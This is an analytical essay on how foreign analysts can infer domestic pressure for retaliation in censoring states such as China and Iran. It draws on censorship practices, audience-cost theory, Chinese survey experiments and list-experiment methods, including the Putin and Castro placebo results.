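# Judging domestic pressure for retaliation in countries that censor speech

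## What outside analysts are trying to infer

Domestic pressure for retaliation consists of demands from a country's public or elites that the government respond to a foreign attack, when ignoring those demands would harm its leaders politically. Foreign governments try to gauge this pressure because it affects what the attacked state will do next. In a democracy, they can read polls, newspapers and opposition speeches. In a state that censors speech, the government influences nearly all such material, so analysts rely on the social-media posts it permits, evidence of deleted posts, protests that the police allow or break up, the wording of state newspapers, and a small number of surveys. Most of the research concerns China, with Iran and Russia as the usual comparisons.

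Anyone who has attacked a state that censors speech must judge whether its leaders can withstand domestic pressure to retaliate. If they can, a private message and some way of saving face may end the matter. If they cannot, the attacker should expect retaliation even from leaders who would rather hold back, and should have considered that before attacking. This question has come up for decades in disputes over islands and borders, and it comes up again in proposals to strike a rival's AI facilities.

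Specialists disagree even about China. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes two camps. One holds that popular nationalism drives policy from below, including on Japan and the United States, because leaders want to be popular. The other holds that the party manipulates public opinion from above and uses it as a tool of policy. The disagreement is partly a real dispute about how China works and partly a result of using one phrase for several different things.

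### Four things under one name

Private opinion is what people think, whether or not they say it. Public discourse is what people say in public and in the media, and the speakers are often a small minority. Domestic pressure, as defined above, means demands that would hurt leaders if they ignored them. Leaders are boxed in when they would prefer restraint but expect it to hurt them more at home than retaliation would hurt them abroad. Analysts can easily confuse these by assuming that anger online means the public is angry, and that public anger means leaders must act.

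People can be privately enraged without public discourse showing it. In an invented case, a missile destroys a radar station on an outlying island and kills forty soldiers of a state that censors its press. Most citizens hear of it from friends and relatives and are enraged, but the censors remove every mention within the hour. A foreign embassy that relied on social media would report that the public was calm.

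Suppose the censors do not intervene, and within a day the main platforms carry a hundred thousand posts calling for revenge. Some come from paid accounts, and most of the rest come from people who post about the armed forces every week. This is a lot of public discourse, but it may put no pressure on the leaders, who know that the posts will become fewer once the platforms get new instructions and that nobody who wrote one can remove a minister.

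Leaders come under pressure when someone can hurt them. Suppose the senior commanders let the president know that they will not back another term if the deaths go unanswered. The president cannot ignore that threat, but it may not force the president to retaliate. The president may have wanted to retaliate from the start, or may think a war would do more damage than the generals could and decide to endure their anger. The threat forces the president to act only if the president would rather let the matter drop but expects that to be more damaging at home than a counter-strike would be abroad. This can happen without a single angry post, since generals can make their views known offline.

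Leaders' own preferences are the hardest part to document, and analysts often skip them. Andrew Chubb, who studies the links between Chinese domestic politics and foreign policy, argues in *Chinese Nationalism and the “Gray Zone”* (2021) that public approval of a state's action does little to prove that public pressure caused it. He says analysts also need some basis for believing that the decision-makers' preferences were softer than the public's. He applied this standard to nine cases of Chinese coercion at sea and found three in which popular feeling plausibly played a role. Even in those three, it was unclear whether Beijing would otherwise have acted differently.

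The term "public opinion" adds to the confusion. In an endnote to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Chubb points out that it means both the opinions of the general population and the opinions people express in public. The Chinese word *yulun* (舆论) has the same double meaning. When a Chinese diplomat cites *yulun* as a reason for not making a concession, the remark may refer to the population's views or to a run of newspaper editorials. Chubb reserves "public opinion" for attitudes and uses "public discourse" for what people express. "Private opinion" is a safer label for the attitudes because readers are less likely to mistake it for published opinion.

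Surveys give some reason to think that Chinese internet users are more hawkish than the public as a whole. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* summarises work by the Stanford professors Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, who found in 2018 and 2019 that most respondents wanted the government to defend China's territory by diplomatic and economic means where possible, to avoid military conflict. Jessica Chen Weiss, drawing on five other surveys, found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, and those of internet users and elites more hawkish still. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a person can want a larger naval presence in the South China Sea without wanting war, as many of Pan and Xu's respondents did. If Weiss is right about internet users, an analyst who reads only online opinion will overestimate how hawkish the country is.

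### How the state shapes the evidence

Deletion is the most familiar tool. The head of China's internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Communist Party's theory journal, quotes Xi Jinping's warning that a party that fails the test of the internet will also fail the test of holding power for long. Zhuang also reports that the authorities removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, figures that David Cowhig (2026) published in English. The totals include everything the regulator considers illegal or undesirable, so they don't show how many posts were political. Censors whom the regulator watches closely do much of the work. According to leaked documents described by RNZ (2025), they must pass several exams, partly to keep their platforms from being suspended or closed, and guidelines forbid even candles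 and flowers where they might look commemorative. Algorithms now do a growing share of the filtering.

Search blocking is less visible. The platform leaves a post up but returns no results when people search for words in it, so strangers don't find it and the author sees nothing wrong.

Censoring governments also have tools that add speech, so an outsider who counts posts in China is counting some by paid internet commentators. CSET's *A Different Kind of Army* puts the number of these commentators at 2 million and quotes a county office's instructions to them to forward, like and comment quickly to guide discussion.

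Party and state agencies issue instructions to editors almost daily, according to Sarah Cook (2017) in *China Media Bulletin*, and these govern both the press and the platforms. Freedom House analysed more than 500 leaked examples and found that the vast majority ordered "negative" actions, such as deleting an article. Leaks were already becoming rarer by then, though HRIC (2026) notes a later batch of 718 directives that one video platform received between 2017 and 2020. Some orders are not what an outsider would expect. When Meng Wanzhou came home in September 2021 after a long legal fight involving the United States and Canada, the authorities could have presented her return as a nationalist triumph, but a leaked directive told state media to keep the details "low key and watered-down", as VOA (2021) reported.

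A government can also shut down the internet, and Iran did so in both of its recent wars. During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, the Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* recorded disruption from 13 June, a near-total shutdown from 18 June and full service again on 25 June. The second shutdown, which followed the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026, left most Iranians with little more than domestic networks and state media, according to the German broadcaster DW. By 5 April the monitoring group NetBlocks was calling it the longest nationwide shutdown on record (Khaleej Times, *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). Cloudflare (2026) measured only a partial recovery in traffic from 26 May. The authorities also cut phone lines at times, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions*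 (2026).

The blackout removed most of the social-media evidence when analysts needed it most. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) traces the restrictions to nationwide protests against the government months before the war. Officials cited national security in 2025. Analysts could not tell from the blackout alone whether the government feared public demands for revenge or for a new government, since either fear would lead to the same blackout.

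Besides silencing people, China's Communist Party steers public discourse by loosening and tightening controls and by prompting commentary. This practice, called opinion channelling, grew out of "guidance of public opinion", an older and more defensive doctrine that dates from the crackdown on the Beijing protests of June 1989. David Bandurski recounts in *Guidance of Public Opinion* that party officials blamed the spread of the protests on newspapers, which had taken up the students' cause after the party leader, Zhao Ziyang, suggested opening up the news a little. The doctrine was meant to keep such coverage out of the press.

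In June 2008 Hu Jintao told the media to set the agenda as well. Bandurski interprets the speech in light of two events that spring. Beijing had sealed off Tibet during unrest there, and foreign media defined the story. After the Sichuan earthquake, Beijing allowed fairly open coverage and to a large extent defined the story itself. China Media Project's *Grabbing the Megaphone* (2010) defines the newer term, "channelling", as the old controls combined with an active effort to push official agendas through commercial media.

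In his Asia Society report, Chubb compares Chinese officials to the operators of a dam with hundreds of sluice gates, which they open gradually to direct public feeling towards a chosen issue. They do this by issuing official statements, using attention-seeking outlets such as the *Global Times*, and quietly easing censorship. He contrasts two crises on the Indian border. During a 72-day standoff in 2017, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and its propaganda organs warned that the public was losing patience. In 2020, after clashes that killed dozens of soldiers, it tried to keep public knowledge of the crisis to a minimum. An analyst who measured pressure by public anger would have found more of it in 2017, when Beijing chose to publicise the crisis.

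### How much a sign is worth

A sign's diagnostic value is how much more likely it is to appear when domestic pressure leaves leaders little choice but to retaliate than when they can still choose restraint. Many signs that look alarming are weak evidence because they appear in nearly every crisis.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, an analyst puts the chance that leaders are boxed in at 30%. Angry posts appear in 80% of the cases where leaders are boxed in and in 60% of the cases where they are not. Out of 100 such crises, 30 involve leaders who are boxed in, and 24 of those produce angry posts. The other 70 crises produce angry posts 42 times. The analyst who sees angry posts is therefore in one of 66 crises, of which 24 are the kind that matters:

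(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The posts have moved the estimate from 30% to about 36%, which should hardly change anyone's plans. Angry posts appear in 80% of the boxed-in cases and 60% of the others, so their diagnostic value is 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3. A sign that appeared in 60% of the boxed-in cases and only 10% of the others would be rarer, but it would have a diagnostic value of 6 and would raise the same 30% to 72%. With the original numbers, a crisis with no angry posts lowers the estimate to about 18%, but only if people could have posted. Under a shutdown like Iran's, silence is not evidence either way.

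Collecting more signs helps less than one might hope, because the signs may not be independent. Two independent signs, each with a value of 1.3, would bring the estimate to about 43%. But if angry posts, a fierce editorial and a stern remark from the foreign ministry all follow from one decision in the propaganda department, the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

Angry posts are weaker evidence when a government wants to look constrained, as governments often have reason to. Scholars since Thomas Schelling have argued that domestic constraints can help a state in international bargaining, for instance through audience costs, the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a threat or commitment and then backing down. A government under no real pressure may therefore leave angry posts up, or pay for more of them. If that raises their frequency in the unconstrained cases from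 60% to 80%, the posts carry no information and the estimate stays at 30%. Leaders who are under real pressure but want restraint may instead delete the posts, because each one makes restraint harder. If that also cut the frequency in constrained cases to 60%, angry posts would become evidence *against* such pressure, and the estimate would fall to about 24%. Nobody knows the true frequencies, but there is fairly clear reason to discount any sign that a government can easily produce.

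Official complaints about public opinion are weak evidence of how nationalism affects policy. Chubb sets out three models of how it might matter in China. Leaders may take a hard line to protect their legitimacy with the public, rival factions may exploit nationalist feeling against one another, or the state may use it as a tool against foreigners. Diplomats would tell their counterparts about an angry public under all three models, so their complaints do little to show which is right. If they never mention the public, that counts somewhat against the third.

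In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (2026), Chubb argues that vivid mass anger draws foreign attention to a state's threats, while the state's visible handling of that anger provides assurance that the threats are conditional. He credits a wave of online nationalism with helping China deter Philippine resistance at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, in 2012. On that account, a foreign ministry that follows Chinese social media may learn what Beijing is threatening, even if it cannot tell whether public anger would keep Beijing from backing down.

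The timing of public anger is a better guide than its volume to whether it pushed a government to act. If anger builds before the government hardens its policy, public pressure may explain the change, but if it comes afterwards, the government probably encouraged it. In Chubb's nine maritime cases, any surges of nationalism tended to follow the Chinese action, and he concludes that the authorities were channelling opinion behind a policy they had already chosen. Timing is much less useful as a test after an attack, because the attack itself will anger people before the government has decided anything.

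## Whether leaders who control speech can be forced to retaliate

After an attack, leaders who would rather hold back are boxed in only if four things are true:

1. The public wants retaliation and would not settle for something milder.
2. People would blame the leaders for holding back.
3. That blame could cost the leaders their positions, or something they value almost as much.
4. The leaders know this, and fear it more than they fear the consequences of retaliating.

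Anyone who says that Beijing or Tehran would have no choice but to retaliate is asserting all four claims. If an analyst gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. The argument can also be made about pressure from generals or senior officials instead of the public, but then the same four claims have to be true of them.

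### Broken threats and unanswered attacks

Much of the research concerns leaders who make a threat and then back down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Leaders who back down incur an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. In an invented example, a leader would lose 10 units from a war and 4 from giving up a disputed island, so the leader would give up the island. If a month of public threats adds an audience cost of 7, the leader would lose 11 by giving up the island and would rather fight. Because the other side can see this happen, public threats can be more convincing than private ones.

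Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expected that side to be the democracy. In his model, visible military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account before they entered.

The victim of a surprise attack may not have threatened anything. Fearon separated the loss from conceding the issue itself, which is the same whenever a leader concedes, from the losses that build up during a crisis, and he counted audience costs among the latter. Snyder and Borghard (2011) stress this distinction in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided clear commitments, and publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched what the leader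 had said. In the few cases where a broken threat seemed to matter, the public had been hawkish before anyone made the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people objected to the broken threat or to the soft policy.

Leaders have more reason to worry about seeming weak after an attack. Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public may punish leaders for weakness, and that people care about national honour whether or not their leaders have threatened anyone. They cite Thomas Schelling's observation that a person who publicly declines a game of chicken has already played it. A promise to retaliate would make doing nothing more damaging for a leader. A government that has never said what it would do if someone bombed one of its bases therefore has more freedom to choose its response than one that has sworn to answer any strike on its soil.

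### Who can punish an autocrat

Fearon expected autocrats to have weaker domestic audiences because they don't depend on voters. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that leaders can be punished for backing down even without voters. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) summarises her three conditions: some group at home must be able to punish the leader, it must dislike backing down, and foreigners must be able to observe both. In most autocracies that group is a small elite, such as a politburo or a military junta.

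Members of such an elite have to coordinate before they can remove a leader. Each might join if enough others did, but an official who acts alone may end up in prison. Leaders who personally control the secret police can find and punish critics before they organise, and those who control appointments can fill the top posts with people who would fall with them. Saddam Hussein controlled both. Nikita Khrushchev didn't control the KGB, and the officials who removed him in 1964 secured its cooperation first. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their jobs afterwards, so they had little to lose from his fall.

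Weeks tested her argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999, assuming that states are less likely to resist a threat they believe. She estimated that states resisted about 27% of threats from democracies, a similar share from single-party states, and 48% from personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security forces. She put post-Soviet Russia and the Islamic Republic of Iran in a mixed category, whose threats met resistance as rarely as those from democracies.

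The test is indirect because it measures how foreigners reacted to threats, not whether anyone at home punished a leader. It is also old, and it classed China as a single-party state. If Xi Jinping now personally controls appointments and the security services, China has moved towards the type of regime in which Weeks would expect the elite to be least able to punish the leader.

Censorship does little to protect leaders from their own officials. Senior officers will know that a missile hit a base and what the leader had promised beforehand, even if no newspaper mentions either. They will also know more than the public about how a counter-strike could go wrong, which may give them better reasons for restraint.

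The evidence on what Chinese elites want is limited and mixed. Elites were more hawkish than the general public in the surveys Weiss drew on, but Li and Chen found members of the Communist Party less likely than other respondents to turn against a government that backed down. Few if any of the people surveyed could remove Xi. Li and Chen cite Susan Shirk's 1993 estimate that fewer than 500 people, namely the Central Committee, the revolutionary elders and the top military commanders, choose China's top leaders. Researchers can't realistically survey this group.

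The threat to autocrats from ordinary people may have grown relative to the threat from plotters. Pan, Xu and Xu report in *Disguised Repression* that coups accounted for 33% of authoritarian regime changes between 1946 and 2000 but only 9% between 2001 and 2017, as mass action became more important. These figures count changes of regime, so they would exclude a case like Khrushchev's, in which colleagues replaced the leader but kept the system.

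### What Chinese respondents disapprove of

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. They recruited them through a commercial online panel, so the sample was younger, better educated and more urban than the country's population. The first two waves copied an American experiment by Michael Tomz. Respondents read that one foreign country had invaded another. Some then read that China stayed out, and others that China threatened to intervene but backed down. In the mildest version, China only made a verbal threat. Because it took no action against the invasion in either case, any difference in approval should come from the empty threat.

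Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher after an empty verbal threat than when China simply stayed out. The increase was 5.6 points in the first wave, too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size, and 14 in the second. Tomz had found an increase of 16 points in the United States. Other respondents read that the government went further before it backed down:

| What the government did before backing down | Extra disapproval in China (points) | Extra disapproval in the United States (points) |
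|---|---|---|
| Threatened verbally | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, no casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force, with casualties | 13 | 32 |

In the American sample, the penalty grew once the government had used force, much as in Fearon's model. In the Chinese sample, it fell after a display of force and rose again only when Chinese soldiers had been hurt or killed. Li and Chen suggest that the public gave the government credit for showing force. If they are right, Chinese leaders could send ships or aircraft and then call them back with a smaller penalty than if they had only made verbal threats. Most of the people who came to disapprove after a verbal threat would otherwise have been neutral, and the small fall in approval was not statistically significant.

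China officially opposes intervening in other countries' affairs, so respondents may have found the scenario strange. The third wave used a United Nations peacekeeping mission instead. Disapproval rose by 7.3 points when China promised troops and never sent them, and by 10 when it sent them and withdrew halfway through. When asked why, 62% of those who disapproved mentioned damage to China's reputation or credibility.

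In all of these scenarios, China had made a commitment about someone else's conflict. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the situation of a country under attack. It reports two survey experiments in China and a quasi-experiment that used real events, American naval patrols in the South China Sea, in place of random assignment. When people saw an incident as a provocation, they disapproved more of the government if it failed to act toughly. This differs from the familiar idea that people rally behind their leaders when foreigners threaten them. Leaders can also bring this pressure on themselves, since remembered or exaggerated provocations can have the same effect as real ones.

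A naval patrol is a much milder provocation than an air strike, so these results may understate the effect of a strike. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence elsewhere that attacks can make people more determined to resist, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain why. Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that many Chinese people would disapprove if their government did nothing after an attack.

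A government that does not retaliate can usually still talk tough. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested the effect of such talk in two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats even though the government did not act on them. A foreign ministry that warns of grave consequences after a strike may therefore be making it easier to hold back. A threat that names a target or a deadline would be more worrying, because respondents disapproved more when the government abandoned threats of that kind.

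### How leaders and their opponents can make concessions easier

Analysts often assume that public opinion would stop Chinese leaders from backing down once a crisis had started. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways leaders might reduce this pressure. Their 2015 survey experiment in China presented a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They measured baseline support for concessions, and then how approval of the leader changed when the concession came with one of five justifications or circumstances.

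Four of the five versions raised approval. In these, the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's identity as a peaceful nation, pointed to the damage that conflict would do to the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. In the fifth version, the leader backed down in response to American military threats, and approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks.

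These comparisons are with an unexplained concession, so they show which justifications help but not how popular a concession could become. Still, the sanctions result is a serious problem for the argument that the public would accept nothing short of force. Some people who want their government to act will apparently accept an economic measure, and a government that controls the news is well placed to present one as a strong response.

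The exception is a problem for an attacker who plans to prevent retaliation by threatening worse. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, an American strategy of making conflict more damaging could constrain them further. They measured approval but did not test whether it constrains leaders. They also cite evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis.

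A threat can embarrass leaders at home only if people there hear about it. American officials could deliver it privately, and censors could suppress any leak, though censors would find it harder to hide an explosion near a large city. The results don't show whether the four helpful justifications would still work if a leader used them after an American strike. People might accept an appeal to China's development, or they might see it as an excuse for giving in to the Americans.

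In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek tested three ways a state can make it easier for its opponent to concede: counterthreats, reassurance, and normative framing, which presents the concession in moral terms. He found that they can reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the damage people think it does to their country's reputation. The result for counterthreats is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, in which an American threat made matters worse. One possible reason is that the United States was an outsider in a dispute between China and Japan, and people may resent yielding to an outsider more than yielding to their original opponent. Even if so, the United States could not rely much on counterthreats if it had carried out the attack itself, because it would be both the opponent and the country whose threats Chinese respondents most disliked giving in to.

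Quek and John Koo studied a related idea during the trade war between the United States and China, in *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024). They found that some ways of presenting a retreat as a win reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for backing down. But when the American side described the outcome as its own win in the same terms, it could undermine this effort, even if America was the one backing down. An attacker who wants the matter to end there should probably let the other government claim a success and avoid boasting about its own.

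Quek also ran experiments in Japan with Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago, described in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024). The strategies that reduced the domestic political damage from backing down generally did not help the country's reputation abroad. Leaders who face no trouble at home may therefore still retaliate to deter the next attack. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a response to domestic pressure, particularly if the leaders cite public anger.

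### From disapproval to danger

In their third wave, Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Of the 2,063 who answered, 40% said they would do nothing, and many of them added that ordinary people's opinions don't matter. Another 17% would complain on social media, 14% would talk to friends and 11% would complain to the government, while 15% had no complaints. Only 46 people, or 2%, mentioned protest. The share was 4% among those who had disapproved of the government's conduct in the peacekeeping scenario. Even if some people hid their willingness to protest from the pollster, a 12-point rise in disapproval falls far short of threatening the party's rule.

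Li and Chen give more weight to the complaints on social media. They argue that online disapproval could lead to street protest, and that autocrats have more to fear from losing power than elected leaders do because they may also lose their freedom or their lives. But they acknowledge that they don't know how leaders perceive this disapproval or react to it.

Leaders can also change the public mood before it becomes dangerous. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, and when it appealed to a shared history of injustice at foreign hands. In *Managing Nationalism* (2024), Quek and Samuel Chan tested the persuasion methods the Chinese government uses to contain hostility towards foreigners. These methods made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about it didn't change. They worked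 less well on highly patriotic citizens, whom a nervous leader would presumably most want to calm.

The government's control has limits. For *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion during the trade war, Yue (2021) collected more than 500,000 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social-media platform, and found that they differed considerably from the official line. Yue also surveyed over 3,000 Chinese citizens, in August 2018 and January 2019, about hypothetical outcomes of the dispute. Respondents approved of the government standing firm because it strengthened China's reputation for resolve, but approved less when they thought about the economic losses. In the first survey, the losses affected their approval less than 20% as much as reputation did. By the second, after the trade war had fully escalated, the figure was around 50%, and among people with a more favourable view of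 the United States, losses and reputation mattered about equally.

This is some of the best evidence that a demand for toughness can weaken as people learn its downsides, because the dispute was real and respondents were living through it. But tariffs don't kill anyone, and an attack on home territory might make people much angrier than a trade dispute does, or much more afraid of what could follow. Experiments about other kinds of conflict can't show which reaction would be stronger. *To war or not to war*, an article about the islands that Japan and China both claim, points out that earlier experiments on justified retreats never described a country as having lost the disputed territory. People may forgive leaders more easily for stepping back from a fight that has not begun than for leaving a completed attack unanswered.

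Defenders of the argument can accept most of this and reply that leaders worry about rare disasters more than about average opinion. Suppose restraint gives leaders a chance *p* of losing power and retaliation gives them a chance *q*. If losing power would be as bad for them as *L*, and the other costs of retaliating come to *C*, they will prefer to retaliate when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 1, losing power is a hundred times as bad for leaders as the other consequences of a limited counter-strike. If restraint carries a 3% risk of losing power and retaliation a 1% risk, the left-hand side is 2 and the leaders will retaliate, although they would almost certainly have stayed in power either way. If retaliation carries a 2.5% risk, because a war might go badly, the left-hand side falls to 0.5 and they will hold back. So the reply is right that a small risk can be enough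 to force leaders to retaliate. But their choice then depends on a difference of a percentage point or two between risks that nobody can measure, and leaders who fear losing power also have to consider the danger of losing a war.

The argument that public anger can force a leader to retaliate, even where he controls speech, is stronger when he has rivals. An official who wants to replace the leader needs to know whether others would join, and an unanswered attack that has angered the whole country gives them all an obvious time to act and a respectable reason. Public anger then only has to convince a few powerful people that the others are ready to act. This is more plausible than crowds storming government buildings, but it works best where officials can talk to one another safely, so the argument is weaker the more personally the leader controls the police.

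Fear of unrest also doesn't always push leaders towards retaliation. They may worry that crowds who gather to denounce a foreign country will turn on their own government, and decide to keep the subject quiet. Yue found that the trade war and the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands made people somewhat more hostile to foreigners but left general support for the government unchanged, which gives leaders little reason to expect a reward for confrontation. Leaders who fear unrest can also censor, arrest people or announce sanctions, and may find these safer than a counter-strike.

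Leaders act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Citizens who hide their opinions from pollsters have even more reason to hide them from the police, and officials may tell a powerful leader what the leader wants to hear. Leaders could therefore retaliate to satisfy a demand that hardly exists, or hold back without realising how many of their own officials have lost patience.

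## Whether surveys can recover private opinion

Pollsters in a censored country can ask questions that its newspapers would never print. But respondents can't be sure who will see their answers, and some will say what seems safe. Researchers have spent years trying to measure this self-censorship, mostly by asking about leaders and governments. They know much less about how it affects answers about war and retaliation.

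### Why hidden opinions can surface suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views because of the expected consequences of honesty. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including their leaders. In a September 1977 study, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that many Iranians hid their opposition while the Shah looked strong, which was part of the reason he looked strong.

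In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x* and chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

*R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*R* is what people gain from being known to hold *y*, the view they express in public, and it grows as more people publicly hold the same view. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*, their private view. Nobody expects to change the government single-handedly, so people consider only how speaking out would affect them personally. Those who feel most strongly will speak when few others have, and the rest wait until more people have spoken.

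A secret ballot can show that a government is in danger without showing when the danger will arrive. For example, ten people might all privately want a new government, but each will say so only after others have. Two of them are waiting for one other person to speak, a third is waiting for two, a fourth for three, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for nine. Nobody speaks until one of the first two becomes angry enough to speak alone, and soon all ten have spoken. A secret ballot would have shown ten people in favour of change both a year earlier and the day before.

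The same could happen with a demand for revenge. If censors hide the deaths of forty soldiers, many people may be furious while each assumes that few others know or care. An unexpectedly large funeral could show them that many others are angry too, and the government could suddenly face pressure to retaliate. An analyst trying to foresee this would need to know how many people want retaliation, what they would risk by saying so, and how many others they believe agree with them. Most surveys cover only the first. They also count everyone equally, whereas Kuran gives more weight to a lieutenant stationed in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region.

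Kuran takes private preferences as given when people decide whether to speak, but evidence from Russia suggests that these preferences can shift too. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues found that presenting Vladimir Putin to respondents as less popular reduced their support for him, even when they could answer without revealing their own view. So news that others are angry may make some people angrier, as well as making it safer to show anger.

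### How a list experiment works

A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking any individual to reveal it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people support a military strike in response to an attack. The pollster randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500.

One group sees three harmless proposals: higher pensions, a ban on smoking in restaurants, and longer school holidays. The other group sees the same three plus "a military strike in response to the attack". Everyone says how many of the proposals they support, but not which ones. If 80% support higher pensions, 50% the smoking ban and 30% longer holidays, people who see the short list will support 1.60 proposals on average. If the average for the longer list is 2.05, the strike must account for the difference:

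2.05 − 1.60 = 0.45, or 45%

If 60% say yes to a direct question, the method suggests that 15% of the public claim to support a strike but privately don't.

The estimate is much less precise than an ordinary poll, because people's views on pensions and smoking add noise. If opinions on the four proposals are unrelated, the margin of error here is about 11 points, compared with 3 points for a direct question put to all 1,000 people. The pollster would need about 12,700 respondents to get the list estimate within 3 points. A small sample can therefore detect widespread lying but will often miss a modest amount.

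The list also fails to hide some answers. Respondents who support nothing on the longer list have to say "zero", which reveals that they oppose the strike. In this example they make up about 4% of the group. If the government is calling for revenge and they all say "one" to be safe, the estimate rises to 49%. Researchers call this a floor effect. The ceiling effect is the same problem for people who support all four proposals. If the government has chosen restraint and they are afraid to say "four", the estimate drops to about 40%. Researchers try to limit both effects by including proposals that few people would support together.

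Carelessness causes a different error, called artificial deflation. People may overlook an item when they count, and may do so more often when the list is longer. If that lowers the longer list's average by an extra 0.1, the estimate falls from 45% to 35% and apparent lying rises from 15 points to 25, although nobody has hidden anything more. A researcher can check for this with a placebo list, in which the added item is something nobody has a reason to lie about.

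### Putin's popularity and the Castro problem

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments in early 2015 to estimate support for the Russian president. Respondents who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92, according to the team's later memo for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia. That implies 81% support for Putin, against 86% when interviewers asked directly. With about 1,600 respondents, the five-point gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers concluded that Putin's popularity was mostly real.

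They repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after his ratings had dropped and the state had become more openly repressive. This time the lists put his support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers, which looks like strong evidence of fear. But they had also tested other figures:

| Person and date of survey | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% | 23 |
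| Fidel Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |

Russians had no obvious reason to lie about Castro, a foreign leader who had died, or about Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982. If the method exaggerated hidden opposition to them by 22 points, it could have done the same for Putin. People did have a reason to hide support for Navalny, an opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested. If the lists undercounted his support as well, it was higher than either figure.

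In a follow-up article with data up to mid-2022, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report that a naive reading of the data would put Putin's popularity 10 to 20 points below the polls. They could not be certain, but on balance they thought the polls were roughly right. They say in their memo that without the placebo lists they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims.

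### How much Chinese respondents hide

Estimates of how much direct questions overstate support for the Chinese government vary widely. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found a gap of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, cite earlier results ranging from 4 points in a face-to-face survey to 28 in an online one. The low figure may partly reflect the face-to-face setting, since interviewers have seen respondents count the list items on their fingers.

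Three political scientists at the University of Southern California surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Asked directly in June, 94% supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments produced estimates between 65% and 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best for the country was 86% when people were asked directly and just over half in the list experiments. When asked directly, 8% said that fear of repression kept them from protesting, while the list estimate was nearly 40%. The researchers treat their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

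That last result suggests that fear helps explain why so few of Li and Chen's respondents mentioned protest. But as long as that fear keeps people from protesting, it still protects the government.

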